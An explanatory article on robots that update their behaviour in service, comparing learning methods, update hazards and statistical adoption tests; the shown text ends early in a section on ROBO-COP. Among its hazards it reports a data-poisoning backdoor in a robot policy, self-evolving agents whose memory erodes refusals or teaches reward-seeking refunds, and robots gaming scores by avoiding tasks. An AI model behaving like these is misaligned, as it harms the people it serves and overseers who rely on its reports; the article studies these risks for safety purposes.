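Georgia Tech's system for learning cases can deliver its updates as a finished batch or continuously. According to *Learning Behavioral Parameterization Using Spatio-Temporal Case-Based Reasoning*, by Likhachev, Kaess and Arkin, engineers can freeze the system's case library after training and before real missions, or let the robot keep learning during missions.

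Georgia Tech's project also used several methods at different levels of one robot's software. Learning momentum adjusted the gains, cases switched between whole sets of gains, and Q-learning chose between groups of behaviours at a higher level. This division is sensible because the Q-table stays small when it covers only a few ready-made options, and another method handles the continuous numbers. But it also makes faults harder to trace. If the robot starts to pass people too closely, the cause could be a gain, a case or a table entry.

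### Demonstration followed by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning for imitating constrained reaching movements* (Guenter, Hersch and colleagues, 2007) used reinforcement learning to handle situations the teacher had not demonstrated. A person guided the arm of HOAP3, a small humanoid robot made by Fujitsu, through 26 demonstrations of putting an object into a box. The researchers then placed an obstacle in the arm's path.

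The software fits a statistical model to the demonstrations and uses it to generate a typical speed for each moment of the movement. It blends this with a simple controller that pulls the arm towards the target:

command = (1 − γ)·(pull towards target) + γ·(learned speed), with γ = ((T − t)/T)²

Here t is the time since the movement began and T is its duration. At the start, γ is 1 and the arm follows the learned speed alone. Halfway through, γ is 0.25, and at the end only the pull towards the target remains.

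Reinforcement learning begins only if this blend fails to reach the target. It changes the average speeds in the statistical model, using a reward that penalises departing from the demonstrated speeds and finishing away from the target. The reward for this task does not include the obstacle, which matters only because it can block the arm from reaching the target.

The demonstrations also control how the robot explores. The software adds random variation to each part of the movement in proportion to how much the demonstrations varied there. This keeps the robot's experiments closer to what the teacher showed than uniform random changes would.

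All the learning took place in simulation, because Guenter and colleagues thought it unrealistic to make 100 or 200 attempts on the real robot. A computer of the time could run 300 simulated attempts in about 40 seconds. In a typical example, the software needed about 330 attempts if it stopped at the first adequate path past the obstacle. Finding the best movement under the reward took about 1,370 attempts and produced a similar path.

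Guenter and colleagues also compared the complete system with a version that used reinforcement learning without the pull towards the target. Over 23 starting positions, the complete system averaged 1,253 attempts and the version without the pull averaged 3,495. Most of the difference came from positions where the obstacle was not in the way, because the complete system succeeded there on its first attempt while the other version kept searching for an optimum. Both versions started from the demonstrations, so the experiment does not measure how much the demonstrations helped.

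Demonstrations could also hold the robot back, because the learner was penalised for departing from the teacher's movement even after the obstacle made that movement unsuitable. From low starting positions, the reinforcement learner without the pull often found no solution within 10,000 attempts. Guenter and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping the demonstrated bell-shaped path while passing between the obstacle and the box.

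For a second task, grasping a chess queen, they added a penalty for entering a zone around the piece so that the hand would not knock it over. The arm grasped the queen correctly on the first attempt when it started in front of the piece, but the software again failed to find a solution from some starting positions near the limits of the arm's joints.

The more recent experiments by AgiBot and by Shi and colleagues also compare the methods only in pairs. None of the studies, old or new, tests demonstration, stored cases and reinforcement learning separately on the same robot and task, so they do not support an overall ranking of the three.

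### What changes, and by what standard

The three methods would be difficult to rank because they are not alternatives of the same kind. For example, a robot might store every moment of a porter's driving as a situation x and an action a, then drive by finding the stored situation nearest to the present one and repeating the porter's action. This nearest-neighbour policy is behavioural cloning, with zero loss on the recordings as long as no situation appears twice with different actions. It is also a case library, except that it doesn't record how each action turned out.

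A single correction can also serve all three methods. When the porter stops the robot in front of the trolley, the software can fit gains to the porter's action or store the episode as a case. It can also treat the takeover as a sign that the robot's previous actions were bad, and use them as low-scoring examples for reinforcement learning.

It is clearer to classify an update by what it changes and by what standard.

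| What changes | Standard: match a person's actions | Standard: a score for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or network parameters | Gains fitted to a porter's driving | RECAP |
| Stored records | The nearest-neighbour policy | Georgia Tech's cases tuned by speed towards the goal |

Learning from demonstration and reinforcement learning differ in the standard they use to judge behaviour, while case-based learning is mainly a way of storing what the robot has learned. The standard largely determines what evidence engineers must collect and whose judgement they rely on. Where a change is stored has more effect on how widely it applies and whether anyone can read or remove it. How quickly the robot's behaviour can be updated depends mostly on how often engineers let the software retrain and install the result.

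Some systems judge behaviour by more than one standard. Guenter and colleagues' reward combines likeness to the teacher with success at the task, and RECAP combines scored attempts with human corrections, which it always treats as good. Ram and Santamaria's reward measures how well a case matches its surroundings, which is neither likeness to a teacher nor success at the task. The label "reinforcement learning" hides this difference, so it helps to ask what standard their system uses.

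MemoryVLA, a recent robot policy, resembles a case-based method. According to Qin and colleagues, it retrieves features from a memory bank and combines them with its current ones to guide its next actions. The bank's contents change, but in their account such memory supplies context that a single camera image lacks, such as what the robot has already done. That requires no judgement about whether the earlier actions were good, so there is no standard to put in the table. MemoryVLA's use of memory counts as updating only if the bank's contents persist and affect later tasks.

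OopsieRecover is easier to classify by what it changes and what standard it uses than by the names of the three methods. It changes a set of stored penalties, and its standard is a vision-language model's explanation of why the operator intervened. Engineers could probably remove one bad penalty without retraining the network, but they would have to check the model's explanations as well as the operator's actions to find it.

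## What can go wrong when a robot changes its behaviour in service

The surest way to avoid a bad update is never to install one. Engineers would test a robot once, freeze its configuration and leave it alone. The argument for this policy runs as follows:

1. Safety evidence belongs to the configuration that engineers tested.
2. An update produces a different configuration.
3. So the evidence does not apply to the updated robot.

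The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's framework for AI deliberately rules out "adaptive or continuous learning" in safety-related systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Robot-safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed before deployment, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the standards offer no clear way to recertify a machine whose behaviour changes afterwards.

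But test evidence applies only to a configuration running on a particular body in particular surroundings. The delivery robot was tested in empty corridors, and once the corridors filled up, those tests no longer described its working conditions, even though its software had not changed. Worn brakes would undermine the tests in the same way. Test results therefore also stop applying to a robot whose software is frozen, though usually more slowly and without anyone having decided that they should.

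The second premise is true, but a different configuration may still be the same in some respects that matter. Whether old evidence still holds after a bounded change depends on which property it was about. Suppose the tests showed that the robot stops safely from 1 metre per second, and a separate device caps its speed at 1 metre per second. That result holds for any new pair of gains. Other results may not hold after even a small change. If g2 rises from 0.82 to 0.84, the command between two people standing side by side goes from 0.016 to −0.008 metres per second, and the robot backs away from the gap instead of creeping through it.

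The argument therefore supports testing every update more than it supports refusing them all. Updates have an advantage over drift because engineers know when they happen and can examine them first. The EU's AI Act seems to assume that some systems will keep learning. Under *Recital 155*, as given on the European Commission's page, providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale, partly to catch risks from systems that continue to "learn" in service.

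The practical case for freezing behaviour depends on what updates do to robots. Seven hazards matter most, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Hazard | Methods most exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while exploring | Reinforcement learning, cases tuned by random changes | Worked examples |
| Forgetting a rare skill | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, case libraries that delete | Simulated and real robot arms |
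| Feedback loops | All three | Worked examples, one software agent |
| Bad teaching data | Demonstration | A real robot arm |
| Bad advice in memory | Cases stored as text | Software agents |
| Parts that no longer fit | All three | Argument |
| Outdated body model | All three, and frozen robots | Argument |

### Harm while exploring

Exploration harms someone when the robot tries an action to see what happens and causes an injury, a fright or a broken arm. Because it makes some choices at random, the delivery robot still drives boldly on one trip in twenty after it has learned to prefer caution. If it makes 40 trips a day and one bold trip in eight ends in a near-collision, patients will have one about every four days. That rate does not fall as the robot learns, because the exploration rule does not depend on what the robot has learned.

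Reinforcement learning carries the most risk, but some methods that use stored cases or demonstrations are risky too. Georgia Tech's case-learning system also tries random changes, and both DAgger and human-gated correction run the robot with an unfinished policy.

A comparison of the robot before and after learning leaves all of this out. Nguyen and colleagues propose a separate measure, the transient cost, which adds up the usefulness lost at each step between a change in conditions and the robot's recovery. It would count the late lunches during a week of practice. Near-collisions would need to be counted separately, because a week of good deliveries could otherwise hide them.

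### Forgetting a skill the robot seldom uses

Forgetting is the loss of an ability the robot already had, caused by learning something else. In a neural network, many skills share the same parameters. Fine-tuning changes these parameters to reduce the error on the new recordings. If those recordings never show the robot backing out of a lift when the alarm sounds, the loss function does not penalise damage to that ability.

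Nguyen and colleagues define the forgetting rate after update τ as

φ(τ) = (1/|K|) · Σ [max a_k(τ′) − a_k(τ)]

The sum runs over K, the set of skills the robot has mastered. The score on skill k after update τ is a_k(τ), and the maximum is the best score of any version so far, including the present one. If the best version passed 95 per cent of its lift tests and the present one passes 80 per cent, the lift adds 0.15 to the sum.

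φ will usually be above zero even when the robot has lost nothing, because a best score from a handful of trials is partly luck. It also counts harmless losses, such as skill at using a corridor that builders have since closed. Nguyen and colleagues say that some forgetting is necessary.

The standard experiments on forgetting are in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The robot learns tasks one after another from 50 demonstrations each and loses access to earlier tasks as it goes. Forgetting is the drop in success on a task between when the robot learned it and later checks, averaged over those checks and over tasks. On ten tasks with the same objects but different goals, the drop was 82 percentage points with plain fine-tuning on each task in turn. It was 34 points with experience replay, which mixes some of the old recordings into the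 new training data, and 6 with PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task. Plain fine-tuning was also the quickest way to learn each new task, so an engineer who looked only at the latest skill would have chosen the method that caused the most forgetting.

Those networks were small and trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) repeated the experiment with two large pretrained models. When training included a fifth of the old data, forgetting almost disappeared on a suite of ten object-handling tasks. Without any old data, the same models lost 70 and 75 points. A few steps of further training quickly restored skills that seemed lost, which suggests that the models had kept much of the underlying knowledge. Quick retraining is useful for a task like folding laundry, but less so in an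 emergency, when the robot needs the skill at the first attempt.

The result on physical robots is similar. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. On five single-arm tasks, separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9. A single model fine-tuned on the five tasks in turn averaged 31.4 at the end and scored 0 on the second task it had learned. With replay of recordings from earlier tasks, it averaged 97.2. Storing only 2 per cent of the recordings, about ten per task, was enough to prevent forgetting on average.

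Zhu and colleagues argue that simulation tends to understate the problem. Simulated tasks resemble one another, and the pre-training data for large models may already include them. Some experiments also scale the robot's actions using statistics from tasks it has not reached yet, which a deployed robot would not have.

Reinforcement learning carries the most risk during practice, but it may do the least damage to old skills. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large pretrained model on LIBERO tasks one after another, without replaying old data. Forgetting was 1 point or less on all three suites they report in detail. They attribute this to the combination of the pretrained model, learning from the robot's own current attempts, and an adapter that limits training to a small correction to the original parameters. Removing any one of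 these increased forgetting significantly. Their results come only from simulation.

These experiments tested tasks such as stacking, pressing and folding, not safety skills. For fine-tuning, it is fairly safe to infer that a rarely used safety skill would be affected in the same way, because the mechanism depends on what the new data leave out, not on what the skill is for.

Replay also protects only the behaviour recorded in the store. Suppose the delivery robot makes 14,600 trips a year and has to stop suddenly for a person on one trip in 500, or about 29 times. If its software keeps a random 2 per cent of trips, there is a 55 per cent chance that the store contains no emergency stops. Zhu and colleagues divided their store equally between tasks, which would solve this problem only if somebody had listed stopping for people as a task.

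Forgetting is more visible in a case library when records are deleted, as the fire-alarm case showed. But a record can also lose its influence while it is still stored. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), a study of software agents, reports that new memories can not only push out useful old ones but also suppress or compete with them. Counting the records would not reveal this, because the old record is still there but is never retrieved.

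### When behaviour selects the data

A robot in service collects data only from the situations it encounters, and its behaviour partly determines those situations. This can create a feedback loop, in which an update changes the robot's behaviour, the new behaviour changes the next batch of data, and that data pushes the next update further in the same direction.

Suppose the delivery robot retrains each week on its own successful trips, and a trip counts as a success if lunch arrives on time. Bold trips succeed 90 per cent of the time and cautious ones 60 per cent. If a share b of this week's trips are bold, next week's share is

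b′ = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.6(1 − b))

The ratio of bold to cautious trips grows by half every week. Bold trips make up 20 per cent of the total at the start, 27 per cent after one week, 65 per cent after five and 94 per cent after ten. Their share never rises by more than about 10 percentage points in a week, so an engineer who compares each version only with the one before it may never see a change large enough to question.

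The original fault is that the score does not account for frightened patients, but the loop makes this fault worse than a single round of training would. The loop also makes the fault harder to repair, because by the tenth week only 6 per cent of trips are cautious and the robot has few recent examples of careful driving to learn from.

A feedback loop can also involve people. Staff who have learned that the robot drives close will step aside sooner. The robot then records that people always make room, which supports driving even closer. These records don't show how a visitor who has never met the robot would react.

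All three methods can produce feedback loops, in which a robot's current behaviour limits what it learns next. A robot that copies corrections gets them only for mistakes people can see. A case library fills with the situations that its existing cases lead the robot into. When a fleet shares its learning, as AgiBot's does, every robot runs the same policy, so they may all avoid the same places. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot with some choice over its tasks can score well by avoiding those it would fail.

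### Bad recordings

A malicious contributor of teaching data can try to plant a fault that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears, which security researchers call a backdoor. Honest errors rarely produce this kind of fault.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested the idea on a real robot arm with a small vision-language-action model. The arm had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a square. They trained one model on 320 uncorrupted recordings, a second on those plus one corrupted recording, and a third on those plus three corrupted recordings. The corrupted recordings linked a particular word in the instruction to an irrelevant pose.

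With three of them, the robot never completed the task when the instruction contained that word. It moved to the pose and stayed there. With ordinary instructions it succeeded about half the time, like the model trained only on clean data. Testing with ordinary instructions would therefore have missed the fault, although 30 such trials per model are too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate.

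A model trained with a single corrupted recording succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time when an unusual word was present, against about 50 per cent without it. The recording explains only part of that difference, the fall from 27.8 to 6.7 per cent, because the model trained on uncorrupted data also succeeded just 27.8 per cent of the time when the word was present.

The experiment covered one task, one model and one kind of fault, and a delivery robot that stands still is more often a nuisance than a danger. Bühler and Schutera did not test whether the same approach could make a robot do something harmful, or whether so few recordings would be enough in a dataset of many thousands. They are concerned because hobbyists and laboratories now pool recordings from many unvetted contributors. A hospital that trains only on its own porters' driving is less exposed than one whose supplier pools data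 from every customer. Reinforcement learning and case-based learning share the risk to the extent that they reuse outside recordings or outside labels of success and failure.

### Bad advice in memory

A robot that stores its experience as text can collect advice that was sound when written but is harmful later. The direct evidence comes from software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

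*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong without anyone intending it. The paper examined four things an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of a coding system | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

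Models that trained themselves on their own data also gradually became less safe. Agents that made and reused tools acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, though Shao and colleagues had built each of the 25 cases around a known type of security flaw.

Stored experience can cause an agent's behaviour to go wrong suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it began to offer refunds it should not have given. Shortly before, it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds bring good ratings. A monthly check could easily miss such a change until well after it happened.

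This can happen even when an agent's memory contains nothing bad. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven language models gather experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful instructions. One setting was a simulated household, the closest this research comes to a robot. All seven models carried out more of the harmful household instructions after gathering experience. GPT-4o, for example, carried out 29.0 per cent of them, up from 21.2 per cent.

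In a second experiment, five models carried out an average of 23.3 per cent of the harmful household instructions without stored experience and 29.9 per cent with it. The longer input did not cause the increase, because the figure was 22.7 per cent when Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with ordinary instructions of equal length. They attribute the increase to the content of the records, which describe how to complete a task but seldom when not to do it. For example, a note on how to light a stove becomes dangerous if the model is told to light it next to something flammable. In a web-based test, retrieving more records at a time made the problem worse.

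The remedies so far are partial. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original rate. Zhao and colleagues found that adding records of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests. Leaving the memory out works better, but the agent then loses whatever it had learned. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when agents answered the same queries without memory.

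How far this applies to robots depends on the design. LEXP and RoboDoctor keep written records, so they are close to the arrangement that failed in software. After a month of successful trips, a delivery robot built like this might hold the note "People step aside if you keep moving", and its software might retrieve that note when the robot is facing two parked wheelchairs. The inference is weak for a library of numerical gains, because there is no language model whose willingness to refuse could erode. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Nobody has yet measured the effect on a physical robot that writes its own notes.

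### Parts that no longer fit

An update can also do harm even when every part of the robot works as designed. For example, a better person detector can leave the robot stuck in places it used to get through.

Stopping distance is a more dangerous example. At speed v, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at b metres per second squared, the distance is

0.3·v + v²/(2b)

A hospital requires a robot that carries soup to stop within 1.5 metres. One team uses new demonstrations to raise the robot's cruising speed from 1 to 1.4 metres per second. Another team reduces its braking from 1 to 0.7 so that the soup does not spill.

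| Configuration | Speed | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 m |
| Faster driving only | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.40 m |
| Gentler braking only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.01 m |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.82 m |

Updates can each pass when their teams test them against the current version, but fail when combined. Nguyen and colleagues point out more generally that a badly scheduled update can destabilise a robot even if each change is acceptable by itself. Any of the three learning methods can cause this, and the risk grows with the number of parts that learn separately.

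The robot's stored model of its own body is one of those parts. Suppose the braking software is unchanged, but the brakes have worn until they deliver only 0.7. If the stored value is still 1, a simulation of the faster driving predicts a stop in 1.40 metres and the update passes, but the real robot needs 1.82 metres. Nguyen and colleagues regard this kind of drift as a fifth route to misevolution, one that software agents do not have. They consider it especially serious because a check that relies on the body model will have the same errors.

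Learning can hide a hardware fault. A robot with a worn left wheel pulls to the left, and after enough corrections it learns to steer slightly right. It drives straight again, so nobody checks the wheel. When a technician eventually replaces it, the robot veers right on its first trip, even though the repair was correct and the software has not changed.

### More lunches and worse stops

Suppose the hospital installs both updates, one for faster driving and one for gentler braking. The engineers keep scores for four skills, and the current version has the best scores so far.

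| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering on time | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Arriving without spills | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Using the lift | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stopping for a person who steps out | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The average rises from 0.885 to 0.92. The forgetting rate is 0.09 divided by 4, or about 0.02, which looks negligible. With 40 skills it would be about 0.002. The formula weights every skill equally, so losing nine points on emergency stops counts the same as losing nine points on the lift.

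The updated robot still recognises the person and brakes, but it arrives faster and slows down less sharply. No network has forgotten anything, so replaying old recordings would not help. Whether the engineers notice the change depends on how they define the skill. If the test is "stop from 1 metre per second within 1.5 metres", the robot passes, because it needs only 1.01 metres. Its score falls only if they test it at its new driving speed.

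Some might defend this trade-off because the updates result in about 1,900 more lunches arriving on time over 14,600 trips a year. With 29 emergencies a year, failed stops rise from about 0.3 to 2.9, which is one more for roughly every 720 additional lunches on time. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs an approval rule that rejects any update that makes certain skills worse, even if the average improves.

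The improvement in punctuality would be clear within a week, but the problem would be slow to appear in the robot's service record. In the first month the robot makes about 1,200 trips and meets two or three emergencies, and there is a 79 per cent chance that it stops in time for all of them.

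## Testing a candidate configuration before it is adopted

A candidate configuration must pass an adoption test before it replaces the current one. The worse emergency stops would take months to show up in the hospital's service records, so the test has to detect them beforehand, usually by running both configurations on the same tasks and comparing the results.

The test can lead engineers to adopt a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or to reject one that is better. They usually limit the probability of the first error, often to 5 per cent, and then run enough trials to make the second unlikely. Putting the first error first suits robots, because a wrong rejection leaves the hospital with the robot it already had. However, any problem with that robot, such as frightening patients, will then continue.

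### How many trials are enough

Suppose the candidate stops in time in all of 300 staged emergencies. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So the test rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In general, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

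This test is hard to pass. The hospital's current configuration fails 1 per cent of its emergency stops, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Even a robot that fails one stop in 1,000 would be rejected 26 per cent of the time.

Comparing two configurations takes more trials still. If their true success rates are p0 and p1, the number needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

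The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

| Incumbent | Candidate | Trials for each |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 92% | 19 |
| 68% | 76% | 490 |
| 90% | 95% | 431 |
| 99% | 90% | 97 |

The last row covers the hospital's loss of emergency stops. At 29 a year, 97 emergencies would take more than three years to occur, so engineers have to stage them.

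A test may find no significant difference between the candidate and the incumbent only because it had too few trials, so this result does not show that the candidate is as good. For a safety skill, engineers should start by assuming that the candidate is worse by more than some margin, and adopt it only if the trials rule that out. If both configurations have a true success rate of 99 per cent, ruling out a drop of two percentage points takes about 300 trials of each.

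### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when the candidate is obviously better. But stopping as soon as the candidate is ahead raises the risk of adopting one that is no better, because each look at the results is another chance for it to be ahead by luck. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) simulated this for two equally good policies, with a look after every 100 trials up to 1,200. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent wrongly showed one of them to be better 16 per cent of the time.

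Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In the N-SCORE method of Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, the incumbent and the candidate take turns at the task. A running measure of evidence, X, starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the software sets

X ← X · (1 + ξ·(r1 − r0))

Here r0 and r1 are the scores of the incumbent and the candidate, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how much each pair can change X. If ξ is 0.5, a pair in which only the candidate succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the incumbent succeeds halves it. The engineers stop and accept the candidate as better when X reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

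If the candidate is no better, X does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. N-SCORE also adjusts ξ during the test, using only the results of earlier trials.

An earlier method, STEP, performs slightly better when trials are scored only as success or failure, but it needs a maximum number of trials set in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) applied it to results from real robot arms. Longer training had raised the success rate at folding a towel from 56 to 92 per cent, measured over 50 trials each. STEP would have confirmed the improvement after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum. On putting a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded 68 and 76 per cent of the time, and STEP had not established which was better after 100 trials each. By the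 formula above, that comparison would have needed nearly 500 trials each.

Giving partial credit for completed subtasks can reduce the number of trials needed to choose between configurations. In five comparisons on real robots with a budget of 500 trials, N-SCORE needed 286 trials with partial credit, while STEP needed 376. However, the configuration with the higher average score may complete fewer tasks. For example, a delivery robot may cover more of the route on average but finish fewer trips.

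### A lucky champion

Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, uses a language model to run repeated rounds of training and testing. In one simulated campaign, it tried to raise a small vision-language-action model's success rate above 70 per cent on ten LIBERO tasks. In the second round, a blend of trained versions succeeded in 63 of 100 trials, compared with 55 per cent for the starting model, and the system adopted it. No later version beat that score. When Yu tested the adopted blend over 1,200 trials, its success rate averaged 56.5 per cent.

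The winning configuration's score was probably inflated by luck. Yu estimates that the best of 27 scores, each from 100 trials, overstates the true success rate by 9.8 points on average. Engineers should therefore retest the winning configuration on new trials before they quote its score or use it as the standard for the next candidate.

Yu raised the margin for immediate adoption from 8 to 12 points and gave versions with smaller gains a second, paired test. In a study of eight saved versions from another training run, the stricter margin led to 0.001 adoptions per run of a version that was not truly better, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 under the old rule.

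The stricter margin also led to the other error more often. On tasks not used for selection, the versions chosen with it averaged 50.0 per cent, while the last version in the training run, which could have been installed without any testing, averaged 60.0 per cent. Yu points out that this run improved steadily, which is the easiest case for installing the last version, and that the result would probably reverse for a run that got worse near the end.

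Rejecting every revision that fails a task the old version solved can lower performance. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested rules for accepting revisions to a robot's program code. The default rule required a revision to solve more training episodes than the old code and to fail no more than two that the old code had solved. After eight rounds, success rates on two simulated suites were 75.4 and 81.7 per cent under this rule, and 72.0 and 72.1 per cent under a rule that allowed no such failures.

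One likely reason is that a single lost episode is often due to chance. When Yu repeated 100 simulated trials from the same starting states, the result changed in 22. A missed emergency stop is too serious to dismiss as chance, but engineers can rerun the same emergency many times to find out whether the candidate really handles it worse.

### Testing on old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a candidate would have done from trips the incumbent has already made, so no patient has to meet the candidate first. The standard method is importance weighting. It counts a logged trip more heavily if the candidate would have been more likely than the incumbent to act that way:

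w = product over all steps of π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a bold or a cautious setting once per trip. The incumbent chooses bold 80 per cent of the time and the candidate would do so 40 per cent of the time, so a bold trip gets a weight of 0.5 and a cautious one a weight of 3. A trip scores 1 if lunch arrives on time and nobody has to jump aside, and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 logged trips, 60 per cent of the 800 bold ones and 80 per cent of the 200 cautious ones score 1. The incumbent's average is 0.64, and the estimate for the candidate is

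(480 × 0.5 + 160 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.72

This estimate is uncertain, so *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares a lower confidence bound with the required score. A simple 95 per cent bound is X̄ − 1.65·s/√n, where X̄ is the mean of the weighted scores, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of trips. Here the bound is about 0.67, above the incumbent's 0.64, so the candidate passes. With only 100 trips and the same proportions, the bound would be about 0.55, and the incumbent would stay in use.

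Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the logs to choose a candidate and keep the rest for a single test of it. Testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either one that passed could double the chance of a mistake. On a standard toy problem, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, their method found safe improvements from 900 runs with the most cautious bound and from as few as 50 with an approximate one. The rate of wrong adoptions stayed below 0.6 per cent, when the permitted limit was 5 per cent.

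That limit applies to each update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's figure for repeated updates and shows that the chance of at least one bad adoption over k updates is at most k times the limit. With a 5 per cent limit, this bound reaches 100 per cent at 20 updates and so guarantees nothing from then on. A hospital that updates every week needs a limit of about 0.1 per cent for each update to keep the chance of a bad adoption in a year to at most 5 per cent.

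The method also relies on future conditions resembling those in the logs, which is a problem when the reason for the update is a clinic that opened last week.

### Why long trips defeat the weights

Importance weighting works in the example because each trip has one decision. When a trip has many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. After 50 steps, a trip with a ratio of 1.1 at each step has a weight of about 117, and one with a ratio of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.005, so the first counts more than 20,000 times as much as the second. Over the 500 steps of a 100-second delivery, the same ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of about 5 × 10²⁰.

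Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2015) measured the problem on the toy car with runs of only 20 steps. True scores lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted score could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. One standard formula, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of about minus 5.8 million. Their own method cuts off very large values, which can only lower the average, and gave a useful lower bound of 0.154.

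A small spread in the logged data can also be misleading. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance of the weights rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated runs was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

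One solution is to predict returns with a learned value function and use the weights only to correct its errors. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), this allowed candidates that differed more from the current configuration to be adopted safely. But long tasks remain difficult. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that the older methods, especially those based on weighting, gave unreliable estimates on simulated robots whose runs last up to 1,000 steps.

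Gains cause a different problem, because a robot with fixed gains always gives the same command in the same situation. Its logs therefore contain no trips on which it happened to drive as it would with other gains, and every logged action that the candidate would not have taken gets a weight of zero. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) recommends a learned model of the environment when the candidate is deterministic in this way. A hospital could also let the robot pick at random between a few approved settings at the start of each trip. Each weight would then depend on one choice, as in the example, but the logs would still contain no data on settings the robot had never used.

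### Simulators and learned video models

A simulator can test actions that no log contains. In a physics simulator, engineers rebuild a recorded scene, such as the crowded corridor, and start both configurations from the same position. The program then calculates how the robot and the objects move. Engineers can also use a learned video model, the kind of world model in which policies can practise. The policy acts on predicted camera images, the model predicts the next images, and this repeats until the end of the trip.

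Nguyen and colleagues propose a check of this second kind, which they call a world-model verification gate. It operates within limits set by human oversight. They observe that verification of updates is gradually moving from people to world models.

Simulators are particularly useful for rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for its policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot, which is about one failure in every 2,800 ordinary runs on average. Engineers can see more failures by starting more of the simulated runs in dangerous situations, then correct for this with importance weights. If someone steps in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 500, engineers can make that happen in half of the simulated trips and give each of those trips a weight of 0.004. The weights stay manageable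 because they depend on how each trip starts and not on hundreds of later actions.

A simulator used for an adoption test must rank the candidate and the incumbent correctly, even if its predicted success rates are inexact. Georgia Tech's simulation did not show the benefit of adding learning momentum, so it failed to rank the configurations with and without it correctly. Snyder and colleagues conclude that differences between simulation and reality still make rigorous comparison difficult, for both video models and physics simulators. The methods they review for combining a few real trials with many simulated ones estimate one policy's score but do not compare two policies.

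A hospital can check its simulator against configurations it has already used. If the simulator ranks three old configurations in the same order as their real results, that is weak evidence, because a random order would match one time in six. With five configurations, it would match one time in 120. Even a simulator that passes this check may be inaccurate for a very different candidate. For example, a video model trained on recordings of the current configuration will have had few examples of a robot driving much closer to people. A simulator with a wrong value for the brakes could also rank the old configurations correctly but hide a dangerous stopping distance.

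### ROBO-COP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, built an adoption test into a robot's ordinary work. In their system, ROBO-COP, a general vision-language model called the "orchestrator" writes a short program for each task and keeps notes on what has worked. The program can call scripted movements or a vision-language-action policy.

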